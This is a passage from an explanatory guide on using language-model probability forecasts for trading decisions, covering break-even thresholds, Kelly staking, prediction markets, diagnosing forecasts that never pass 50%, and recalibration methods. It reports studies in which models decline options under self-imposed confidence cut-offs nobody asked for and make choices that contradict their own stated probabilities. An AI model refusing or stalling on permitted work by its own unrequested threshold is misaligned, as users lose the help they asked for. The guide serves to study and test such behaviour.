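For a real trade, g and l are averages over many possible outcomes, and they have to be estimated too. If the average gain is 1.2 times the average loss, the break-even probability is about 0.45 instead of 0.50. An investor who has already subtracted fees from the gains and added them to the losses should leave them out of c, or they will be counted twice. If the money would earn something elsewhere, c should include those expected earnings.

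Instead of declining to buy a share, an investor may be able to bet against it. If the share has a 45% chance of rising, a bet against it on the same terms has a 55% chance of winning. With equal stakes and a cost of 0.04 per dollar, that bet exceeds the 0.52 threshold and earns 0.06 per dollar on average. This works only if the forecast is about the direction of the price. A 45% chance of "profit after fees" doesn't imply a 55% chance of profit on the other side, because a small price move can leave both sides with a loss.

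### Why a few points matter near the threshold

The expected value of acting can also be written as

(g + l) × (p − break-even probability)

An error in p changes the decision only if it moves p across the threshold. Suppose a model states 50% when the true chance is 54%. With equal stakes and a cost of 0.04, the investor wrongly declines. With a gain of twice the loss, both numbers are far above the threshold of 0.33, so the investor invests either way.

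A mistake close to the threshold loses little. The investor in this example forgoes 2 × 0.02, or 4 cents per dollar, but would forgo 36 cents by declining a trade with a true chance of 70%. However, a bias usually shifts every forecast in the same direction, so the small losses add up. Forecasts between 42% and 50% lie just below the threshold for equal stakes, so a bias of a few points could make many of the refusals wrong.

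The formula takes p at face value. Someone who has past outcomes but doubts the probabilities can choose the cut-off from the data instead.

### How much to stake

The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, extends the decision from whether to bet to how much. Let b be the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, and suppose that a losing bet costs the whole stake. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their money multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, the average growth rate per bet is

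p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which simplifies to

f = p − (1 − p) / b

At two-to-one odds, a 45% chance gives f = 0.45 − 0.55 / 2 = 0.175, so the rule is to stake 17.5% of the bankroll. At even odds, a 48% chance gives f = 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, and a negative result means no bet.

Unlike the decision to act, the stake is sensitive to errors at every value of p. At two-to-one odds, each percentage point of error in p changes the stake by 1.5% of the bankroll. Suppose the true chance in the first example is 38% instead of 45%. The bet is still favourable, with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. But someone who keeps staking 17.5% will lose about 0.5% of their money per bet in the long run, because large losses compound.

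The usual protection is to bet less than the full Kelly stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading system for prediction markets that bets a quarter of the Kelly stake because the probability is an estimate. In the example, that is 4.4% of the bankroll. The bankroll then grows by about 0.4% per bet if the true chance is 38%. If the true chance is 45%, it grows by about 1.3% per bet, compared with 3% for the full stake.

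The formula also assumes one bet at a time. Staking 17.5% on each of 100 simultaneous trades would take 17.5 times the bankroll, so each stake would have to be smaller, and smaller still if the trades tend to lose together.

### Three faults with different remedies

A model that loses money or misses good trades may have the wrong probability, choose against its own probability, or pick the right side but stake the wrong amount. Here are examples of all three for a bet at two-to-one odds with a 45% true chance of winning.

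| Fault | Stated chance | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability, consistent choice | 30% | Declines | Forgoes 35 cents per dollar |
| Sound probability, inconsistent choice | 45% | Declines | Forgoes 35 cents per dollar |
| Sound direction, wrong stake | 45% | Stakes 60% of the bankroll | Bankroll shrinks by about 14% per bet |

The two models that decline leave the same trading record, so a reader needs a log of their probabilities to tell them apart. Recalibration would help the model that states 30% but not the one that states 45% and declines anyway.

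In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models mostly chose consistently with estimates that were too high. Other tests have found far less consistency.

### Testing choices against stated probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They used 20 public datasets to write 200 short cases about events such as a student dropping out or a company going bankrupt. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts with a choice and its payoffs, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

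Each choice came in eight wordings that all had the same break-even probability. With a threshold of one in six, for example, three of them were:

- A bookmaker offers a bet with a stake of 100 and a net win of 500 if the event happens.
- A trading desk sells a contract for 100 that makes a net profit of 500 if the event happens and otherwise expires worthless.
- A professional can take a flat fee of 100 or work for 600 that the client pays only if the event happens.

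The prompts never stated the threshold. Across the test, it ranged from 9% to 91%.

Yamin and colleagues measured two kinds of incoherence: how far a model's probability moved once payoffs appeared, beyond the random variation between runs, and how often its decision contradicted the probability in the same reply. When the models answered without reasoning, their probabilities moved by about 16 to 24 percentage points, although the evidence hadn't changed. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their probabilities, and larger models were hardly better. Reasoning step by step cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but smaller models still made many.

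The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities implied. This taught the models to decide consistently with their probabilities but did not make the probabilities more accurate. Contradictions became rarer for every model that answered directly, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. Three of the models trained to reason through the payoffs made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings.

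The models had more trouble with kinds of payoff that were not in their training. When training left out a whole class of wordings, such as both the bookmaker and the trading desk, the models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on such wordings after training than they had before it with step-by-step prompting.

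In another test, half of the prompts omitted one or both of the costs needed to work out the threshold. Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, only 11% to 43% of the time. Asking a model whether to make a trade without giving the possible gain and loss leaves out the same kind of information, and the model will often answer anyway. After training, the models that answered directly were right about what was missing, if anything, at least 85% of the time.

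Larger commercial models can also fail to act on the confidence they state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered ten models one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Answering is better than declining only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10, and only above 99% when it is 100. The models kept answering almost every question, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

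The same study shows how to separate bad choices from bad probabilities. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51%, but only 19% of its decisions matched what its confidence implied. When Wang and colleagues had a program decide whether to answer by applying the threshold to the stated confidence, GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Gemini-3-Flash's score rose only from −0.52 to −0.17. Declining every question would have scored zero, so Gemini's remaining loss came from inflated confidence, which averaged 89%.

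There is also good evidence that confidence influences choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions from its calibrated token probabilities, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o declined far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. They also directly changed the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, which declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered the signal most and 7.0% when they raised it most.

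GPT-4o applied the 77% cut-off under a prompt that advised it that it's better to be "safe than sorry", so the figure isn't a fixed property of the model. But it shows that a model may apply a cut-off nobody asked for. A model that refuses to recommend a trade could therefore put the chance of profit at 45% or at 70%.

The two results may be compatible. Kumaran and colleagues gave models general advice to be cautious or, in a later part of the study, an explicit confidence threshold. The models that kept answering despite heavy penalties had to derive the threshold from the payoffs, and Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues' small models also seem to have gone wrong at that step. Wording mattered even with an explicit threshold. Under the original prompt, Gemma almost never declined until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tested 20 paraphrases, most of which worked much better,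 and used the best one.

A model's decision can also contain information that its stated probability lacks. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision to diagnose, rule out or defer. If the probability captured all the model's information about the patient, adding the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, a statistical test found that the decision added information. The gain in prediction was about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A model's recommendation is therefore worth recording along with its probability.

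### Risk aversion and a test with several odds

Declining a favourable bet isn't always inconsistent, because a model may be averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up for certainty, using gambles worth between $10 and $10 million on average. As the stakes grew, GPT 5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, which means it would accept a sure $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average. A model could therefore give different advice on a $100 trade and a $1 million trade with the same probability of success.

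A simple way to find a model's effective cut-off is to offer it bets on the same event at several odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses bets that win 19, 9, 4 or 2 points or lose 1, which break even at probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. A risk-neutral model that gives the event a 45% chance should accept all four and decline a bet at even odds. If it also declines at two to one, either it is averse to risk or its choice doesn't follow from the probability it stated. It is safer to ask for the probability in a prompt that doesn't mention stakes and have ordinary software apply the threshold.

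### Right about direction, wrong about size

The investment firm Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) describes a game that separates picking a side from choosing a stake. Models saw the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with market moves blacked out. They could bet on or against US shares and 30-year government bonds, using leverage (holding a position larger than their own money). Each model played the same 15 days ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million, and was told to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor.

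| Standard model | Right about direction | Average leverage on shares | Average final wealth | Bets relative to Kelly size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | 10.8 times | $2.59 million | 1.1 times |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | 6.9 times | $1.47 million | 1.0 times |
| Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 times | $0.97 million | 2.7 times |
| Gemini | 42.3% | 11.7 times | $0.49 million | 15 times |

At Claude's average leverage, a market move of about 9% in the wrong direction would have wiped out everything, and US shares have moved that much on seven days since 2000.

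The last column is a rough calculation from the daily returns that Elm Wealth published. Long-run growth is approximately the average return minus half its variance. Multiplying every bet by k multiplies the average by k and the variance by k², so growth is highest when k equals the average divided by the variance. Claude and ChatGPT bet about the right amount for the fastest growth, though only in hindsight. Elm Wealth objects to their stakes because a typical investor wants much less risk than the Kelly rule accepts, about a quarter to a half as much. Grok and Gemini bet too much even by the Kelly standard, and both lost money despite positive average daily returns.

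Versions with more reasoning chose direction better. Claude was right 67.9% of the time and halved its leverage on shares to 5.2 times. Gemini improved to 55.3% but raised its leverage to 14.6 times and lost almost half its money. All four models had correctly explained the Kelly rule when asked to bet on a biased coin. After Elm Wealth told them to read its book on sizing investments, their average leverage on shares fell to between 1.1 and 3.3 times and all four made money, though they were right about as often as before.

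The evidence about stakes is stronger than the evidence about direction. Fifteen days and two markets give only 30 outcomes, and repeating the rounds doesn't add any. The standard error of a success rate is about 9 points, so Claude's 60.7% could be luck. The days were from 2008 to 2022, so the models may also have remembered some of them, although Elm Wealth checked the reasoning of every model except Grok for cheating. Five professional traders who played an earlier version were right 63% of the time, according to Hindustan Times' *Why macro trading is hard*, and they bet more when they were confident and nothing when they weren't.

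When betting on football, models also sometimes fail to use a rule they know. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five models each bet through a simulated Premier League season five times. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled method to set its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the rule but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match.

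Every model lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Poor staking made the losses worse, but Grady and colleagues attribute them mainly to forecasts that were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. A bettor with no advantage over the odds should stake nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4 reached this conclusion and switched to penny bets, the smallest allowed.

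The model may not choose the stake. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two live systems, found that a slider in the software fixed the leverage while market volatility varied 5.7-fold.

### What a forecast can earn against a market price

On a prediction market such as Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if an event happens. A buyer at price q gains 1 − q or loses q, so the break-even probability is q. Two-to-one odds correspond to a price of 33 cents. The Kelly stake is (p − q) / (1 − q), which at that price again gives 17.5% for a forecast p of 45%.

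In real markets, a "yes" and a "no" contract together cost slightly more than $1. If "yes" costs 47 cents and "no" costs 56 cents, buying "yes" makes money on average only if the chance of "yes" is above 47%, and buying "no" only if that chance is below 44%. A forecast of 45% falls in between, so the right decision is not to trade.

To profit in a market, a forecaster needs information that is missing from the price, and a calibrated forecaster may have none. Suppose half of a set of events have a 30% chance and the other half a 60% chance, and the market prices them correctly. A model that always states the base rate of 45% is perfectly calibrated. It would buy "yes" at 30 cents and "no" at 40 cents, but both are fairly priced, so on average it would lose the trading costs.

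Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how accuracy turns into profit. For an event with two outcomes, one of their strategies buys a number of contracts proportional to p − q, or "no" contracts if this is negative. If t is the true chance and the stake is exactly p − q contracts, the expected profit before costs is

½ × [(q − t)² − (p − t)² + (p − q)²]

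The first two terms measure how much closer the forecast is to the truth than the price is. The third, which is never negative, is a bonus for disagreeing with the market. Any forecast that is more accurate than the price therefore makes money on average, if trading costs and the effect of the trader's own orders on the price are small enough. In the calibrated base-rate model example, the accuracy loss and the bonus cancel exactly.

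A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still profit. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the model's forecast is 90%, each "yes" contract earns 10 cents on average. But the inflated forecast would lead a bettor using the Kelly rule to stake 80% of the bankroll instead of the correct 20%. Over many bets, stakes of that size would shrink the bankroll by about 25% per bet.

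Gu and colleagues simulated trades on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Most of the models lost money. Claude Fable 5, one of the best, returned 29% on the money staked using the p − q strategy, with 12 points coming from accuracy and 17 from the disagreement bonus. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but still returned 17%. With full Kelly stakes, both models lost nearly all their money. The simulations assumed that the trades didn't move prices.

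A live test with Gemini 3 turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, although only 51% of its trades won. The researchers present it as a check that the strategy can stay profitable after real trading costs. The test is too small to establish a lasting advantage, since the return falls from 80% to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. For ordinary shares, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its market exposure explained in any run.

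## Finding out why the stated chance of success never passes one half

Suppose a model gives each of 200 trades a chance of profit, and none of the forecasts is above 50%. Their average can't be above 50% either. If the model is calibrated, that average matches the share of trades that make money, so the model can be calibrated only if at most half of the trades do.

If the trades are independent, calibrated forecasts that never exceed one half imply at most about 100 profitable trades, and luck will rarely take the total above 114. If 120 trades made money, the forecasts are too low, but this check doesn't explain why.

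If only 88 trades made money, that doesn't prove the model's probabilities are right. They may be, but the model may also lack relevant information, scale its probabilities badly or answer a different question. The 50% ceiling would look the same in each case, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

### Six explanations and their predictions

1. Success really is less common, and the model is right. Trades then succeed about as often as forecast in every part of the range.
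2. The model has no useful information about the trades and returns a number near 0.5. Trades with higher forecasts then do no better than trades with lower ones.
3. The model ranks the trades well but squeezes its numbers into a narrow band. The success rate then rises much faster than the forecasts.
4. The forecasts carry a fixed offset because the model learned from questions with a different base rate, such as a training set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The forecasts then miss the success rate in the same direction throughout the range.
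5. The question, the option names or the instructions push the answer down. Another wording of the same question then gives a higher number.
6. The model is answering about a different event, such as profit after costs, while the tester counts every rise in price. The forecasts then fit the frequency of profits but not the frequency of rises.

An offset from balanced training questions pulls forecasts towards one half, so it makes them too low only if success is more common than failure. Zając and Dyrek suggest that such an offset caused Jev's errors on the Nasdaq-100, where the events happened less than half the time and the forecasts were too high. A fall of more than 10% happens about 4% of the time, but Jev's average forecast for it was between 16% and 24%.

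The table shows how the same 200 forecasts could turn out under four of the explanations. The model gave 100 trades a 44% chance of profit and the other 100 a 48% chance.

| Explanation | Successes among trades given 44% | Successes among trades given 48% |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 44 | 48 |
| No information | 30 | 30 |
| Squeezed numbers | 30 | 62 |
| Fixed offset | 58 | 62 |

Misleading wording, or a forecast of a different event from the one being scored, can produce the same pattern as a fixed offset, because each can shift all the forecasts together. The tester can't tell these three apart from outcomes alone and has to ask the model new questions. More than one explanation can apply at once, as on the Nasdaq-100, where Jev had both an offset and no measurable skill.

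The first step, before running any tests, is to check that the number is a probability. Earlier sections described missing values recorded as 0.5, unnormalised token probabilities, and Jev's rescaled "confidence". *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that four open decision models compute their confidence field from entropy. On a yes/no question, that field stays below 0.5 until the preferred answer has a probability of about 89%.

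### Comparing the average forecast with the base rate

The easiest test is to compare the average forecast with the success rate in outcomes already recorded. With 200 independent trades, the success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of less than 7 points could be luck. If there are no outcomes yet, the historical frequency of the same event is a reasonable substitute.

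*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares a model's average forecast, which it calls the model's "implicit prior", with the true frequencies on several public datasets. In sentences from financial news, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%, but human readers had labelled 59.5% of the sentences neutral. On a set of social media posts, Jev and two open decision models gave "hate speech" average probabilities of 44% to 58%, but the true share was 30.9%. But when Jev sorted questions by type, its average was within about 5 points of the true share for every type.

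Pooling different kinds of questions can hide such errors. Tang and Zheng describe a study in which Jev's calibration error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168, because the average forecast differed from each benchmark's base rate.

Sometimes the base rate follows from logic, so you can run the test without knowing any outcomes. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Jev's probabilities for the statement "the label is X" should therefore have averaged one third across the three labels, but they averaged 0.380. An investor could run the same test by asking, for each of five shares, how likely it is to have the highest return of the five next month. Barring ties, the forecasts should average 20%.

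A gap between the average and the base rate doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong base rate. Iqbal and colleagues tested the effect of changing the base rate by resampling labelled texts to make some labels more common and others rarer. Over 2,000 moderate changes, Jev's calibration error grew on average by at most about one point more than that of a classifier trained for the task. A single change could do much more damage, and one raised the error rate among the answers that Jev's confidence cut-off accepted by 22 points.

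One likely reason for the small average effect is that a change in the base rate shifts every forecast by the same amount in log-odds. If the base rate falls from 50% to 38%, a forecast of 0.50 should fall to 0.38, but a forecast of 0.98 should fall only to 0.97. The wrong base rate therefore matters most when a model is rarely sure, as it was with the trades.

Iqbal and colleagues also tried to correct Jev's forecasts for the changed frequencies without labels. On the hate speech data, this lowered the calibration error only from 0.271 to 0.254, while a correction fitted to labelled examples lowered it to 0.071. Most of the error existed before the frequencies changed. In the financial news data, the cause may be wording, specifically how a model interprets "neutral".

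### Measuring discrimination inside the band

The same log shows whether trades given a 49% chance of success did better than trades given 43%. The AUC measures this, but if the forecasts are calibrated, their narrow range limits how high the AUC can be.

Take two trades with forecasts a and b, where a is higher. If the forecasts are calibrated, the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is a(1 − b), and the chance of the reverse is b(1 − a). The difference between these is a − b. Averaging over all pairs, with d as the average distance between two randomly chosen forecasts and f as the base rate, gives

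AUC = ½ + d / (4f(1 − f))

For forecasts spread evenly between 42% and 50%, d is about 0.027 and the AUC is only 0.53. A model whose forecasts all lie in that band can't be both calibrated and good at telling successes from failures. If its AUC is 0.70, its forecasts are too close together to be calibrated.

An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret. With 200 trades, its standard error is about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish a calibrated model (0.53) from one with no information (0.50). Distinguishing them would take about 1,800 independent outcomes.

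*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) compared six decision models on generated support tickets, emails and other texts whose correct labels follow from rules. One model, Jev, was a clear example of squeezed probabilities. It was underconfident on every question in the main test, but no other model's confidence was better at ranking its own errors.

The squeezing affected practical decisions. In one test, missing a phishing email counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the best rule was to flag any email with more than a 4.8% chance of being phishing. Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails a higher probability than that, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were phishing. If a trading program's forecasts are all below the break-even probability, the same kind of rule rejects every trade.

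### Asking the opposite question

If a trade has a 45% chance of making a profit after fees, it has a 55% chance of not making one. A tester can ask the model for each number in a separate conversation and add them up. If the total is well below 1, the model leans towards "no" however the question is put.

Li, He and Li ran this test on 480 pairs of statements, such as "the label is neutral" and "the label is not neutral". The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would explain only about 0.013 of that. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read its token probabilities.

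Qwen's token probabilities show how wording can keep a whole column of numbers below one half. In 196 of the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, Qwen answered "no" to both. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" 0.42.

Jev had the opposite bias, answering "yes" to both statements in 31 pairs and "no" to both in only one. The bias was strongest when its first answer was uncertain, between 0.3 and 0.7. In those cases, the two probabilities added up to about 1.13 on average. If the same bias affects Jev's answers about trades, it would raise the forecasts of profit, so it couldn't explain a ceiling at 50%.

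Suppose a model gives 45% to "this trade will make a profit after fees" and 40% to "this trade will not make a profit after fees". The second answer implies a 60% chance of profit, and the average of the two estimates is 52.5%. The wording alone could explain why the first answer was below 50%. A single pair is weak evidence because small mismatches are normal, so the tester should average over at least several dozen trades.

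The second question must be the exact opposite of the first. "Will this trade lose money before fees?" leaves out trades whose gain is too small to cover the fees. Even a correct rewording can lower accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues asked Jev whether an email was safe to treat as genuine, instead of whether it was phishing, Jev's accuracy fell by 23 points.

Passing the test isn't evidence that a model's probabilities are informative. Li and colleagues point out that a model could be perfectly consistent by giving every label a probability of one third, and its opposite two thirds, regardless of the text.

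### Asking about neighbouring events

The tester can check whether the model is giving the probability of a different event by asking for the probabilities of several related ones. For a trade, the tester might ask how likely it is that the price will be higher on 30 June, that selling that day will make a profit after fees, and that the trade will beat an index fund.

Fees alone can produce forecasts just below one half. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall over the next month, and its price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. A fee of 0.5% lowers the chance of profit from 50% to 46%. A model can consistently give 50% for a rise in price and 46% for a profit after fees, so the tester needs to decide which event matters.

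The stated chance of a profit after fees should also be no higher than the chance of a profit before fees, since any trade that makes money after fees also makes money before them. Jev's answers broke a rule of this kind by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of Li and colleagues' checks, so the averages across trades are a better guide than the answers for any single trade.

### Renaming and reordering the options

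As an earlier section described, swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" can mislead Jev. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions in 1,200 questions about invoices, security alerts and similar tasks, and repeated the test with other pairs of names in place of "yes" and "no". A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition after the swap. The table shows how often the models chose a different one.

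| Option names | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% |
| accepted / rejected | 13.8% | 45.8% |
| positive / negative | 4.2% | 48.3% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% |

Jev changed at most 1.3% of its decisions when Sun and colleagues repeated the same request, so neutral names added little to the ordinary variation. With "yes" and "no", the swap lowered Laya's AUC from 0.938 to 0.232, so it ranked the cases backwards, which changing the cut-off cannot correct.

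The swap is deliberately confusing, whereas in ordinary use the name and the definition agree. A trader can run a less confusing test by keeping the definitions, replacing "profit" and "loss", or "buy" and "avoid", with "A" and "B", and presenting each trade with the options in both orders. If the average chance of profit rises from 46% to 54%, the original names were lowering it.

Neutral names can lower accuracy when there are many options. On questions with 3 to 16 options, replacing the names with letters lowered Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The tester should therefore check that the new names haven't made the ranking of the options worse.

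The test should also vary the wording of the instructions. In *TypedBench*, rewording a single rule for setting the priority of support tickets changed Jev's accuracy by as much as 24 points. A few paraphrases are enough to show whether the forecasts depend on one phrase, and at least one version should omit any advice to be careful.

### Removing the relevant information

A tester can delete the news and the company's accounts from the prompts for some of the trades and ask the same question again. If the forecasts don't change, the deleted material had no effect on them, and they probably came from the question alone. If they all move to a single value, such as 46%, the material did affect the original forecasts, though the tester needs the trades' outcomes to tell whether it improved them. The single value is the model's forecast when it knows nothing about the trade.

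Subtracting that value or dividing by it can make calibration worse. When Iqbal and colleagues divided each of Jev's probabilities by its output for blank or meaningless text, the calibration error on the financial news rose from 0.107 to 0.472.

This test is more reliable than looking for forecasts near 0.5, because a model without the necessary information may still give a confident answer. In *TypedBench*, a ticket's priority depended partly on the type of customer. When Sharma and colleagues removed the line giving the customer type, two priority levels fitted equally well, so neither should have received a probability above about 0.5. Jev still gave its preferred level an average probability of 0.89, while three open models divided their probability between the two.

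In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and asked them to choose what the earlier case had decided. For 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the correct option with a similar but wrong one, so that "none of these" became the right answer. Jev still chose one of the wrong options for 30% of these passages, compared with 41% to 61% for three other decision models and 38% to 86% for six ordinary language models. Demir also cites an audit by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, which found that Jev's confidence can stay high when its input contains nothing relevant to the answer.

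Adding an option such as "cannot be determined" is not a good substitute for removing the information. Jev chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right answer was available. But when Yang and colleagues let it hand questions to a stronger model, it did so too rarely.

### Supplying a plain winner

The tester can also write a case with an obvious answer. For example, a company has signed a binding agreement to buy a share for $50 on 20 June, the share costs $40 today, and the fee is $1. The chance of profit by 30 June should be close to 1.

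If the model gives an obviously winning trade a 97% chance of success, neither the software nor the question is keeping every answer below one half. The ordinary forecasts may be low because the trades are hard to predict or because success is less common than failure. If the model gives the winner 60%, its numbers are probably squeezed toward the middle, though the wording could also be responsible. Asking about an obviously losing trade helps to tell these two causes apart. Squeezed numbers will be too high for the loser and too low for the winner, whereas wording that favours "no" will make both numbers too low.

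Cases of intermediate strength make the test more informative, because a model might rate the extremes correctly and still rate the cases in between too close together. Sharma and colleagues wrote four series of complaints, each running from trivial to severe. Jev's severity ratings never fell as the complaints got worse. The two versions of Laya and the smallest of the other open models kept the order in only about half the series. They also compressed the scale, rating cosmetic complaints too high and the most severe ones too low.

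### Changing the stakes

Finally, the tester can describe the same trade with different payoffs and ask for both a probability and a decision. If the chance of profit is 45% and there are no fees, the model should decline a trade that could gain or lose $1, but accept one that could gain $3 or lose $1. It should state a 45% chance of profit both times, provided that the higher payoff doesn't require a larger price move.

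If the probability rises with the potential gain, it partly reflects whether the model recommends the trade. Payoffs also changed the probabilities of the small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested. If the probability stays at 45% but the model declines both trades, the low forecast isn't stopping it from trading, and raising the forecast might not change its decisions.

### From test results to an explanation

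The table brings the results together for a model whose forecasts lie between 42% and 50%.

| Average forecast and success rate | AUC | Result that helps most | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | About 0.53 | Forecasts depend on the facts, and a plain winner gets nearly 100% | Success is less common and the model is right |
| May agree by luck | About 0.50 | Forecasts stay the same without the relevant facts | No information |
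| May agree | Well above 0.53 | A plain winner gets too low a number and a plain loser too high a one | Squeezed numbers |
| Differ | Any | Opposite answers add up to 1, and new wordings and names change little | Fixed offset |
| Differ | Any | Opposite answers don't add up to 1, or new names or wordings move the average | Wording |
| Differ | Any | Forecasts fit the frequency of a neighbouring event | Different event |

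Here is an invented set of 200 independent trades to work through.

| Stated chance of profit | Trades | Trades that made money | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 45% | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| 47% | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| 49% | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The average forecast is 46%, and 88 of the 200 trades (44%) made money. Chance could easily explain the difference. Fewer than half the trades succeeded, as must be the case if the forecasts are calibrated. These figures alone would suggest that the model was right.

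The AUC of 0.70 rules that out, because calibrated forecasts with these values would have an AUC of about 0.53. The gap is around four standard errors, so the model ranks the trades far better than you would expect from its stated probabilities.

The remaining tests also suggest that the stated probabilities are squeezed into too narrow a range. The opposite question gets an average of 53%, so the two averages add up to 99%. Renaming the options "A" and "B" raises the average chance of profit by only one point. Without the news and accounts, every forecast falls between 45% and 47%, so most of the differences between forecasts came from that material. A clear winner gets 63% and a clear loser 30%. Tripling the possible gain changes the decision but not the probability.

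With equal gains and losses and a fee of 4 cents per dollar, a trade needs a 52% chance of success to break even, so a program that used the forecasts as stated would make none of the trades. Yet the 50 trades given a 49% chance succeeded 68% of the time. At that rate, they would earn an average of 32 cents per dollar risked, after the fee.

If the same 88 successes had been spread evenly, with 22 in each group, the forecasts would be unchanged, and so would their maximum and average. But the AUC would be 0.50, which would give no sign that the model could pick out the better trades, and declining all of them would be the right decision at those stakes.

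## Correcting the probabilities

In the last example, the forecasts ranged from 43% to 49%, but the trades' real success rates ranged from 20% to 68%. With a record of past outcomes, a user can replace each stated probability with one that fits the record. The four usual methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and prior shift. All four adjust the probability after the model has stated it, so they need no access to the model.

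The table applies them to those 200 trades.

| Stated chance | Made money | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 20% | 29% | 21% | 20% | 41% |
| 45% | 36% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 43% |
| 47% | 52% | 41% | 52% | 52% | 45% |
| 49% | 68% | 47% | 68% | 68% | 47% |

The comparison overstates how well all four corrections work, because it judges each one on the outcomes used to fit it. A user should fit the correction to older cases and check it on newer ones.

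Three of the methods work with log-odds instead of probabilities:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T, the temperature:

logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

The user picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log-loss on past cases. A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

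The method can work on little data because it estimates only one number, the temperature. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a test by the software company Verne in which Jev was right only 44% of the time when it gave its answer a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a temperature to 50 labelled messages cut the error by a third.

On a question with two options, temperature scaling cannot move a forecast across 50%. It divides the log-odds by a positive temperature, so the negative log-odds of a probability below 50% stay negative. The best temperature for the 200 trades is 0.314, which spreads the forecasts out from 50%, but they needed to be spread out from their own average of 46%. The trades that succeeded 68% of the time therefore end up with a forecast of 47%, slightly worse than before.

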